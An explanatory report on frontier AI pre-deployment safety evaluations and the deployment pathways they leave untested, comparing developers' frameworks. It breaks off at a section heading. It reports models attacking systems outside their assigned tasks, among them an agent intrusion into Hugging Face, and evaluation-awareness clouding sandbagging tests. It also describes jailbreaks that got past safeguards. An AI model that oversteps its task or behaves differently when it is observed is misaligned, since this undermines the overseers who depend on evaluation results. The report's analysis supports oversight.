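# What pre-deployment safety evaluations of frontier AI models cover, and which deployment pathways they leave out

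## What a pre-deployment evaluation tests, and the routes by which a model is used

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a test that an AI developer, or an outside group working with it, runs on a model to help decide whether to release it. This report covers evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as writing working cyberattacks or helping somebody make a pathogen. They also check how the model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

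People later use the same model in a chat window, through software that lets it act on a computer, inside other companies' products and in several other ways. These routes differ in what the model can reach, who instructs it and which protections are on. Every test result comes from one combination of these conditions, and applying it to another combination requires a separate argument.

### One model from training to release

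GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through the usual stages, with some unusual delays. OpenAI trained it on large datasets and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. Training produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, which differ slightly from one another. Testers often have to start on a checkpoint before the final version exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among large developers, lists testing the release version, or something very close to it, as good practice. Some developers test earlier checkpoints and then use automated measures to check that later changes stay small, but the Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

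Astra's hacking ability slowed things down. In early August OpenAI put the brakes on the model's development and release until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Astra was not among them, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).)

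OpenAI's staff were the first people to use Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment test that the model had to pass before internal use, then a period of restricted use, then wider availability inside the company as a coding agent.

Outside groups also tested Astra before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested its behaviour and how easily a monitor could follow its reasoning. Apollo Research spent three days looking for deception and sabotage in a near-final version. Irregular, a security firm, tested hacking, and the nonprofit SecureBio tested biology. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio got four business days, one fewer than agreed. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more are often needed. UK AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards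 and Innovation (CAISI), and one of Anthropic's system cards lists red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) with CAISI.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. On 3 September, it gave the model first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

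The system card came out the same day. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards, and Astra's covers topics from refusals and medical answers to hacking, biology and the model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI wrote the card, but it includes summaries of the outside tests. NPR found that such cards can give little detail about how the testers got their results. The cards can also change after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected Astra's health scores after finding a misconfigured test, and had added two smaller models and an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

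### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures whether a model can do something at all. For example, ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets towards using each one to run its own code. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. The company therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

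A model can be able to do something and never do it unasked, so its behaviour has to be tested separately. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from another hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, and planted a tempting target in the surrounding test infrastructure, outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. UK AISI tested Astra for much the same fault, using simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It's hard to know how much weight to put on either developer's or institute's result. Astra often reasoned that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far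 this changed what it did.

Other tests measure safeguards. Some safeguards are trained into the model, which refuses requests, while others sit outside it, such as classifiers that scan a conversation and block a reply. SecureBio sent a safeguarded version of Astra a mixed set of biology requests. The model refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Both numbers matter because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first.

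The test results a developer needs depend on the safety case it wants to make. A weak result on capability can support an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harm even if it tried. A developer with a capable model has to rely instead on a safeguards argument, which holds that the model's protections will prevent the harm.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. People nearly always use it as part of a system, which also includes standing instructions, tools, filters and anything else the developer has added. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, contained several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that chose between them for each question, and smaller versions that took over when a user hit a usage limit.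 OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, so the system could change even when the models stayed the same.

The instructions and software around a model can change its behaviour a great deal or hardly at all. OpenAI tested several models in realistic office software and counted unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It then repeated the test with the written policy that its users get by default, which sets out when the model should stop and ask for approval. The rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The effect of a safety instruction on one model therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another.

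Evaluators use *configuration* to mean the model version being tested together with its instructions, tools, software, computing budget and safeguards. Sol with the approval policy and Sol without it are two configurations of one model. An *affordance* is something the model has the means to do, such as searching the web.

A *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that feeds the model context, calls its tools and runs it in a loop. OpenAI's coding product Codex is one. The choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a benchmark, then 71% after researchers built a better scaffold.

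*Elicitation* is what testers do to bring out a model's full ability. One simple method is to give the model several attempts, which in the same case raised the score from 71% to 100%. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

A *helpful-only model* is a version without refusal training, which testers use because a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, Astra answered 63% correctly, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%, but counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90%. A helpful-only version answers the questions, so testers don't have to guess how many of the refused ones the model could have got right. It doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how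 changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one (0.35 against 0.40).

### The routes into use

A deployment pathway is a way a model comes into use. The table compares each pathway with the simplest case, a bare model that receives a prompt and returns text.

| Pathway | What differs from a bare model answering a prompt | Example |
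|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The developer adds standing instructions, filters, web browsing and sometimes a router between models; some protections draw on a user's earlier conversations | ChatGPT |
| Developer interface with tools | The customer writes the instructions and connects the tools; the developer's monitoring can depend on which interface the customer picks | OpenAI's Responses API |
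| Agent product | A scaffold runs the model in a loop, sometimes for hours, with access to files, browsers or accounts, so a mistake is an action and not just a bad answer | Codex |
| Fine-tuning service | The customer trains the model further on its own examples, so its behaviour may no longer match what the developer tested | An insurer training a model on its past claims letters |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model, change it and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring; the developer cannot recall it | A downloaded model on a private server |
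| Other firms' products and cloud platforms | Another company adds its own instructions, data and tools, and the developer may not know who the end user is | A travel site's booking assistant |
| Restricted-access version | The developer lifts some safeguards for vetted users | Daybreak Blue; Claude Mythos 5 |
| Internal use | Staff run the model on the company's own code and systems, often before release | Astra as a coding agent inside OpenAI |
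| Later updates | The developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools after the original tests | The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users |

Some of these differences are larger than they appear. Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, uses the same Astra with looser safeguards. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that an attacker can use a flaw) with the default safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Anthropic offers one model under two names, depending on the safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners.

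Safeguards also differ by route. OpenAI runs a monitor over Astra that looks for actions the user did not intend, and in ChatGPT or Codex it can pause the task. For some requests through the Responses API, it can only raise an alert, because those requests arrive without a record linking them to earlier ones. The monitor doesn't cover Astra in the older Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. A company that serves its own customers through OpenAI's interface can attach an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one abuser instead of the whole company.

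### The dimensions of scope

Evaluation scope is the set of risks, configurations and pathways that a test's results are meant to cover. It has at least seven dimensions: the kind of risk, the model version, the affordances, the safeguards, the user, the length of the interaction and when the result holds. In every test, the testers make a choice on each dimension, whether or not they write it down.

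The ordinary form of ExploitGym, which OpenAI used to measure Astra's capability, is a good example because much of its set-up is explicit. It has 869 challenges, drawn from ordinary C and C++ programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. In each one, the model gets the source code, a compiled target, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn these into an attack that runs code on a separate machine and brings back a secret string, the "flag". A second AI checks that the attack used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. The model works offline and cannot install new software during the run. There is a limit on how much text it can generate, but no time limit.

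The score therefore measures only the narrow risk that a model can turn a flaw somebody else has already found into an exploit. It leaves out finding new flaws, moving through a company's network and tricking an employee into giving up a password. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same criticism of capture-the-flag exercises in general. The score also gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that could give a skilled attacker nine-tenths of an exploit would get a zero for that challenge.

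In the test, the model gets its materials and works without a user. But according to OpenAI, most vulnerability research with AI agents involves a person who suggests where to look and steers the agent away from dead ends. An expert working this way might get much more out of Astra than the score implies, and a novice facing the default safeguards might get much less.

Readers cannot always tell at a glance which model version and safeguards a published score reflects. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI notes alongside its chart of exploit-writing results that they show Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not in the default configuration. A reader who skipped the note would assume the chart shows what a ChatGPT subscriber gets.

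Testing a model offline fixes which tools and resources it can use, and two other tests of Astra suggest that these affect the results. Irregular tested it in sandboxes without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it broke out of the protections of a browser build that lacked some of the usual defences, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The targets differed, and "hardened" may not have meant the same thing to both teams, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the web access and helper agents.

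The time a model is given also matters, because a short test can miss differences between models that appear in a longer one. In *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter review of a later Anthropic model, thezvi points out that Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym with a two-hour budget but fell behind with six hours.

An evaluation score can understate what a model will later be able to do, because prompting methods and scaffolds keep improving, often quickly after release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for these improvements or treating results as valid for a limited period. OpenAI describes its capability results for Astra as a lower bound that longer runs, further training or a different scaffold could raise.

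## How results from one configuration are extended to others

No developer tests every configuration of a model it releases. Several outside groups tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, but mostly in versions that customers never used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints that had the biology filters switched off and differed slightly from the deployed model. CAISI and UK AISI each had a checkpoint close to the launch version and another that refused less often.

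To release the model, OpenAI had to use the results from these versions to draw conclusions about all the untested ones. The two main ways developers do this are the inability argument and the safeguards argument, which rely on different assumptions about the untested versions.

### Arguing that no version can do the harm

An inability argument treats the result from the strongest tested version as a ceiling for every other version. For one kind of harm, let $C(x)$ be how capable configuration $x$ is of causing it. Let $t$ be the tested configuration, $R_p$ the set of configurations that somebody could reach through pathway $p$, and $L$ the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. The argument needs

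$$\max_{p}\ \max_{x \in R_p} C(x) \;\le\; C(t) \;<\; L$$

The argument holds only if the tested version falls short of the dangerous level and nobody can reach a more capable version by any route. A single such route is enough to break the argument, however weak the model is on all the others.

Testers can also only estimate $C(t)$ from a score, which may be too low if elicitation is incomplete, so the score plus a safety margin has to stay below $L$.

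The left side of the inequality is the hard part. A customer might build a better scaffold than the testers had, or fine-tune the model on material missing from its original training. With open weights, $R_p$ includes anything anyone manages to do to the model in the years after release. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can stay ahead of attackers only if they have something attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the freedom to fine-tune it for the dangerous skill. Testers lose that advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a government with its own specialists.

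A helpful-only model is the natural choice for $t$, but Astra's protein test showed that it isn't always the strongest version. A careful tester would therefore use the best score from any version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says that the company runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This is a sensible way to cover the reasoning settings that a customer can select, but it doesn't cover better scaffolds or further training.

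The argument is even weaker for the risk that a model might act harmfully on its own. To assess misuse, testers need to find only what a human attacker could get out of the model. A misaligned model might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out, or deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5 and found none on its tasks. The model scored 99.6% on one test that gave it a reason to score below 50%. But in 52% of the samples from that test, its written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of being evaluated, so Apollo could not treat the result as clear evidence of honesty.

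The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a related inference when it eases some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model".

### Arguing that safeguards will stop it

An argument that a model's safeguards are adequate has to hold for each deployment pathway separately. A classifier that blocks dangerous replies in a chat product doesn't block them when someone runs a downloaded copy of the model. The effects of refusal training remain in the downloaded weights, but further training can remove them.

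Here is an invented example. Suppose that people send a model a million harmful requests by three routes, with these results:

| Pathway (invented figures) | Share of harmful requests | Safeguards fail in | Requests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 0.1% | 900,000 | 900 |
| Developer interface | 9.9% | 0.5% | 99,000 | 495 |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.1% | 60% | 1,000 | 600 |
| All routes | 100% | about 0.2% | 1,000,000 | 1,995 |

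The average failure rate is about 0.2%, but the fine-tuned copies produce 30% of the failures while receiving only one request in a thousand. If each attempt is independent, an attacker needs on average about 1,000 tries to get one harmful answer in chat, 200 through the developer interface and fewer than two on a fine-tuned copy, so an attacker who knows this will pick the fine-tuned copy.

The average failure rate can also rise without any safeguard getting worse. If the share of harmful requests going to fine-tuned copies grew from 0.1% to 1%, and chat's share fell to match, the average would more than triple, to 0.74%. A tester could easily miss the fine-tuned copies' failures, because at the original 0.1% share, a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests has a 37% chance of containing none from a fine-tuned copy.

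The average is still useful for some harms. Each harassing message, for example, does limited damage, so the total matters most. OpenAI replayed conversations from an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, with GPT-5.5 writing the last reply. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might break its harassment policy before its other safety layers acted, but warned that such estimates can be significantly biased. The failure rate on the weakest route matters much more than the average for help with a pathogen, where one good answer to the wrong person could be disastrous.

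Developers mix these two approaches. In the GPT-5.6 update, OpenAI ran its safety tests on subjects such as disallowed content and mental health at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because these settings account for the vast majority of usage. The results extend to the higher settings only if longer reasoning doesn't make the model's behaviour worse.

How far a result extends also depends on which layer of protection the test measured. OpenAI ran Astra's main content-safety and jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in its products. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.) A good result on such a test is evidence about any route that uses the same weights, whether or not the filters are on. In GPT-5.5's biology tests, however, persistent experts got the model itself to fail, and a separate classifier caught the serious cases. OpenAI reports that the final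 combination blocked every serious jailbreak its testers had found and verified. That result supports release only through routes where the classifier runs.

A low failure rate on a fixed set of prompts also doesn't show what a skilled attacker could do. UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that works across many requests. The jailbreak obtained prohibited content for every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final set worked because the version OpenAI sent it was misconfigured. OpenAI reports that the final set blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks found in its separate red-teaming campaigns. The evidence for the version that customers received therefore came from OpenAI and its contractors.

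### Results before and after safeguards

In March 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, proposed that developers publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation safety evaluation results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses "pre-mitigation" for a model that refuses nothing and "post-mitigation" for a model with refusal training or filters.

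Together, the two results help a developer decide which deployment pathways to open. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it through its own interface. It shouldn't release the weights, and it would need very reliable safeguards before letting customers fine-tune the model. If a model has no dangerous abilities but readily answers dangerous questions, it may be safe to release now, but its safeguards won't be good enough for a stronger successor. A developer with only one of the results couldn't tell these cases from safer or more dangerous ones.

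Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six developers had published, and found that only OpenAI had reported both properly.

| Developer and models | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with scores and methods | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on an undefined "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without specific refusal rates |
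| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | No | Brief |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Meta had published only one sentence on weapons of mass destruction, in which it reported no meaningful uplift to malicious actors but did not specify which version it had tested. In a separate study of hacking, Meta described some models as "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. Google is the clearest example of why the missing results matter, because it had published no results for Gemini 1.5 without safeguards, even though its cloud platform let customers fine-tune the model without restrictions on the training data. Outside evaluators mostly tested finished models through the developers' interfaces, possibly because they could not get any other version.

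The team then tried its method on four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for them to answer. It had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models with 10–15%.

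o1 and GPT-4o therefore look alike on knowledge and very different on refusals. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary, the team draws its danger lines at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and stresses that both are arbitrary. With the knowledge line at 80%, all four models would count as incapable. The compliance figures are also rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers, and the team did not try to jailbreak the models. The exercise is a fair demonstration of the method, but nobody should use it to rank the models' safety.

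Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer should test refusals even after showing that its model can't do the harm, because the extra results help everyone prepare for stronger models and for safeguard failures. That's true, but I'd put more weight on the deployment pathways than they do.

Testing only refusals gives a developer no information about deployment routes where refusals are removed. If the developer tests only capability, it has no refusal results to fall back on if one route offers a stronger version of the model than the one it tested.

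Reporting has improved since then, at least at OpenAI. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published capability scores alongside the results of attempts to break its safeguards. On one biology test, it also adjusted the scores for refusals, as it later did for Astra. The reduced-refusal checkpoints that CAISI and UK AISI received also partly provide what Bowen and colleagues wanted for government testers. But OpenAI was already the most open of the six developers in 2025, so its progress doesn't show whether the other five have caught up.

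### The dispute over OpenAI's Pro models

OpenAI sells some of its models in a "Pro" version, which costs more and takes longer to answer. Pro uses the same underlying model with more computation, running several lines of reasoning in parallel. Outside observers think it then picks the best result.

When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3, because the underlying model was the same. For GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI called the results from the ordinary GPT-5 reasoning model "strong proxies" and generally did not rerun its safety evaluations. It made an exception for biology, where the ordinary model was already close to the company's High threshold and Pro's extra computation might have made a difference.

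In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi, who writes the thezvi newsletter, argued that OpenAI should instead run its tests for severe risks on Pro, unless a test involved time pressure. If Pro is the strongest version on sale, the inability argument seems to call for this.

The dispute returned in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day. It published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) but no card for Pro. Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work. They had noticed the gap after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. Pro's scores were noticeably higher, and they could find no published safety results to compare them with.

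The critics' benchmark table is weaker evidence, because the dispute is about how far GPT-5.4 Pro is ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the table leaves Thinking out. It does show Pro ahead of Google's and Anthropic's best models on, for example, ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (83.3%, against 77.1% and 68.8%). The critics also could not know what OpenAI had tested privately. They did not think that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing protections also covered it.

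A commenter replied that Pro was probably just scaffolding around the same model. The commenter argued that if OpenAI had shown the model was safe even when a malicious customer built scaffolding around it, OpenAI's own scaffolding was unlikely to make it unsafe. A customer could already get something close to Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. Mahajan and the co-author accepted much of this and edited their post. They still held that the whole system was more capable than the model alone, and that OpenAI's higher price for Pro suggested the company agreed.

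The reply works if the original tests gave the ordinary model as much help as Pro gets. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and that attempts are independent. In eight attempts, it has an 83% chance of solving the problem at least once. A Pro version that picks one of eight answers can't do better than 83%, because it can't pick a correct answer that isn't there. So a test that allows eight attempts and counts any success covers this version of Pro, while a test with one attempt would give 20% and badly understate it. (If Pro combines parts of several answers, even the eight-attempt test might fall short.)

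For GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept the "strong proxies" policy but tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could matter. Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, noted the policy without repeating his earlier objection, though he found the testing as a whole "pretty thin". The biology results allow a direct comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's line for concern or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
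| Hands-on laboratory know-how | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80% |
| General biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | A rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97% |
| Picking out the protein that binds | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 was a good enough proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro on three of the four tests, because both versions scored far from the threshold. On the laboratory know-how test, Pro scored above the threshold and GPT-5.5 scored below it. If this was the 60-question set that OpenAI later used on Astra, Pro was above the threshold by one question. The difference had no practical effect, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology and had turned on the matching safeguards. If OpenAI had relied on this test to argue that GPT-5.5 was too weak to need those safeguards, the argument would have failed for Pro.

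OpenAI did rely on inability arguments elsewhere. It concluded that GPT-5.5 was below its Critical level for hacking, partly because the model had failed to produce a complete working attack on well-protected software. The model could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days in that test, which is at least the kind of help that Pro gets. The hardest test of its ability to speed up AI research asked models to diagnose problems that had each held up an OpenAI project for at least a day. None of the models compared scored above 5.8%, which left a wide margin. The reply looks fairly strong in both cases, but it's weaker for UK AISI's hacking tests, where GPT-5.5's results were still improving when it reached the computing limit.

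Safeguards tested on the ordinary model need to be tested separately on Pro. If the ordinary model gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of dangerous requests, and Pro makes eight independent attempts at each request, there is nearly a 4% chance that at least one attempt is harmful. Pro might discard that answer or select it as the most complete, and only a test of Pro can show which. OpenAI also planned a Pro version of Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). Astra has already reached the Critical level for hacking, so OpenAI can no longer argue that the model lacks dangerous hacking capabilities, and the safety case for Astra Pro depends on whether its safeguards still work with the extra computation.

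## How developers decide what to test

Developers make most decisions about what to test under a safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities they test for, when, and what follows from the results. For example, OpenAI chose under its framework to test GPT-5.5 Pro separately on biology. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Three of the most prominent are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

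OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023 (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, The Free Press Journal). It does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so the April 2025 version still applies.

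| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Frontier models for outside release; agents that substantially advance the frontier | All publicly deployed models; some internal ones | New frontier models, with a possible exemption for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers |
| What triggers a new assessment | An update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability; a change in deployment that makes earlier reports inapplicable | A Risk Report falls due every three to six months; a much more capable model gets its own analysis | First external deployment; a later version whose new capabilities could undermine the case for accepting its risks |
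| Internal use | Counts for significant agents, and for any model at the Critical level | Counts if a model's risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed | Safeguards against sabotage and automated-research risks apply to high-risk internal use; safeguards against misuse don't |
| Elicitation promised | Highest settings, hardly any refusals, best available scaffolds | Significant effort, with no method named in the main text | "Appropriate" scaffolds, computing and other aids |
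| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

### Choosing risks and writing scenarios

A developer first chooses which risks to test for. OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI studies five other areas, including sandbagging and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, but has set no thresholds for them.

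OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its list of risks, and the company now handles it through its usage rules and misuse investigations. This matters most for chat products, because a chatbot that talks to millions of people might gradually change what they believe, and that harm is hard to measure. A chat product can therefore go through every test the framework requires without being tested for persuasion, which is arguably the risk most specific to it.

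OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and EU law, does list manipulation. It also sets a much lower bar for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before it. Google DeepMind has set a critical level for manipulation, and its policy and NVIDIA's are the only two of the twelve on METR's list that name the risk. Two of Anthropic's four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by misaligned AI and one covers automated research. Anthropic also runs hacking tests but has no threshold for hacking.

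Developers next write out how the harm would happen. For a biological weapon, OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from the first idea to release. It tests whether a model can supply sensitive knowledge at these stages and whether it can use the relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. The scenario also specifies the attacker. At OpenAI's High level, the attacker is a novice with basic technical training. In Anthropic's scenario for new kinds of weapon, the attacker is a team that includes recent PhDs and has millions of dollars. It lacks only a specialist with expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have.

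Testers have little reason to try a deployment pathway that no threat scenario mentions. Anthropic's recommendations on weapons list two ways an attacker might get at a model, through "product surfaces" or by stealing the weights. A fine-tuning service or a cloud platform could count as a product surface, but the test designer has to decide whether it does. Anthropic's sabotage scenario does include internal use. The company expects sabotage risk to arise first with models that AI developers use heavily themselves, because those models could interfere with how the developers train and test their successors.

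### Setting thresholds

A threshold turns the scenario into a level of ability that testers can look for. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a broad goal.

Google DeepMind has critical capability levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for significant ones. It also sets alert thresholds, which should trigger early enough that a model cannot reach a critical level before the next assessment. If a model triggers an alert but closer analysis finds it still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may raise the threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would need to see the analysis to judge whether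 it was.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to test directly. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds.

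These thresholds apply to models, so one result can apply to every deployment route. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable for further development and deployment, without separately checking chat, the developer interface or any other route. This is an inability argument, which OpenAI extends to derived models. If a model is below High, versions that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling it (training another model to imitate it) ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

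### What triggers a new test

The three frameworks differ most when a developer changes how people use a model but not the model itself, for example by giving it access to users' email.

OpenAI's text calls for a new assessment when a significant new feature makes the earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. It gives enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as other examples of such changes. Google DeepMind considers whether a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and whether that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. The email feature might not meet that test, because the model is no more capable than before. Anthropic would cover the model in its next Risk Report, perhaps six months later. Its policy requires an analysis before then for a significantly more capable model, but not for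 a new use of an existing one.

Google DeepMind handles gradual change better by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the previous release. If five updates in a row each raised a test score by three points, the fifth would count as a rise of 15. But the first screening relies on general facts like the model's size, its origins and its scores on ordinary benchmarks. An update that improved only one narrow skill, such as protein design, could pass this screening, and the lighter tests for dangerous capabilities that might catch it are optional.

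OpenAI's rule on updates has a similar gap, because an unexpected capability gain can't trigger anything until someone notices it. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have changed. It also considers every six months whether to revise its risk report on its most capable models, but it can skip the revision if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception makes sense if the older model is about to be withdrawn, but less so if customers will keep using it.

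### Choosing the version and the elicitation

OpenAI promises the most on elicitation. It tries to approximate everything that the attacker in its scenario could get the model to do, and it adjusts this effort to the access people will have. If it planned to release the weights, for example, its tests would need to include fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind aims to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model. It accepts that attackers may work harder at elicitation than its own testers do, so it wants its misuse tests to err on the side of caution. When it assesses automated AI research, though, it may use its own researchers' progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. This approach works as long as Google is about as good as anyone at using its own models.

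Other companies promise less. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve policies covered the timing of evaluations, and only seven covered elicitation. Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI made no commitment on elicitation.

Even a strong testing commitment can leave out a product that the developer sells. OpenAI says that it tests at the "highest-capability tier of system settings", which on a plain reading would include its Pro versions, but it has usually treated the ordinary model's results as applying to Pro. The phrase may refer only to the ordinary model's reasoning effort, in which case the commitment never covered Pro and OpenAI has kept it.

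### Running the tests and deciding

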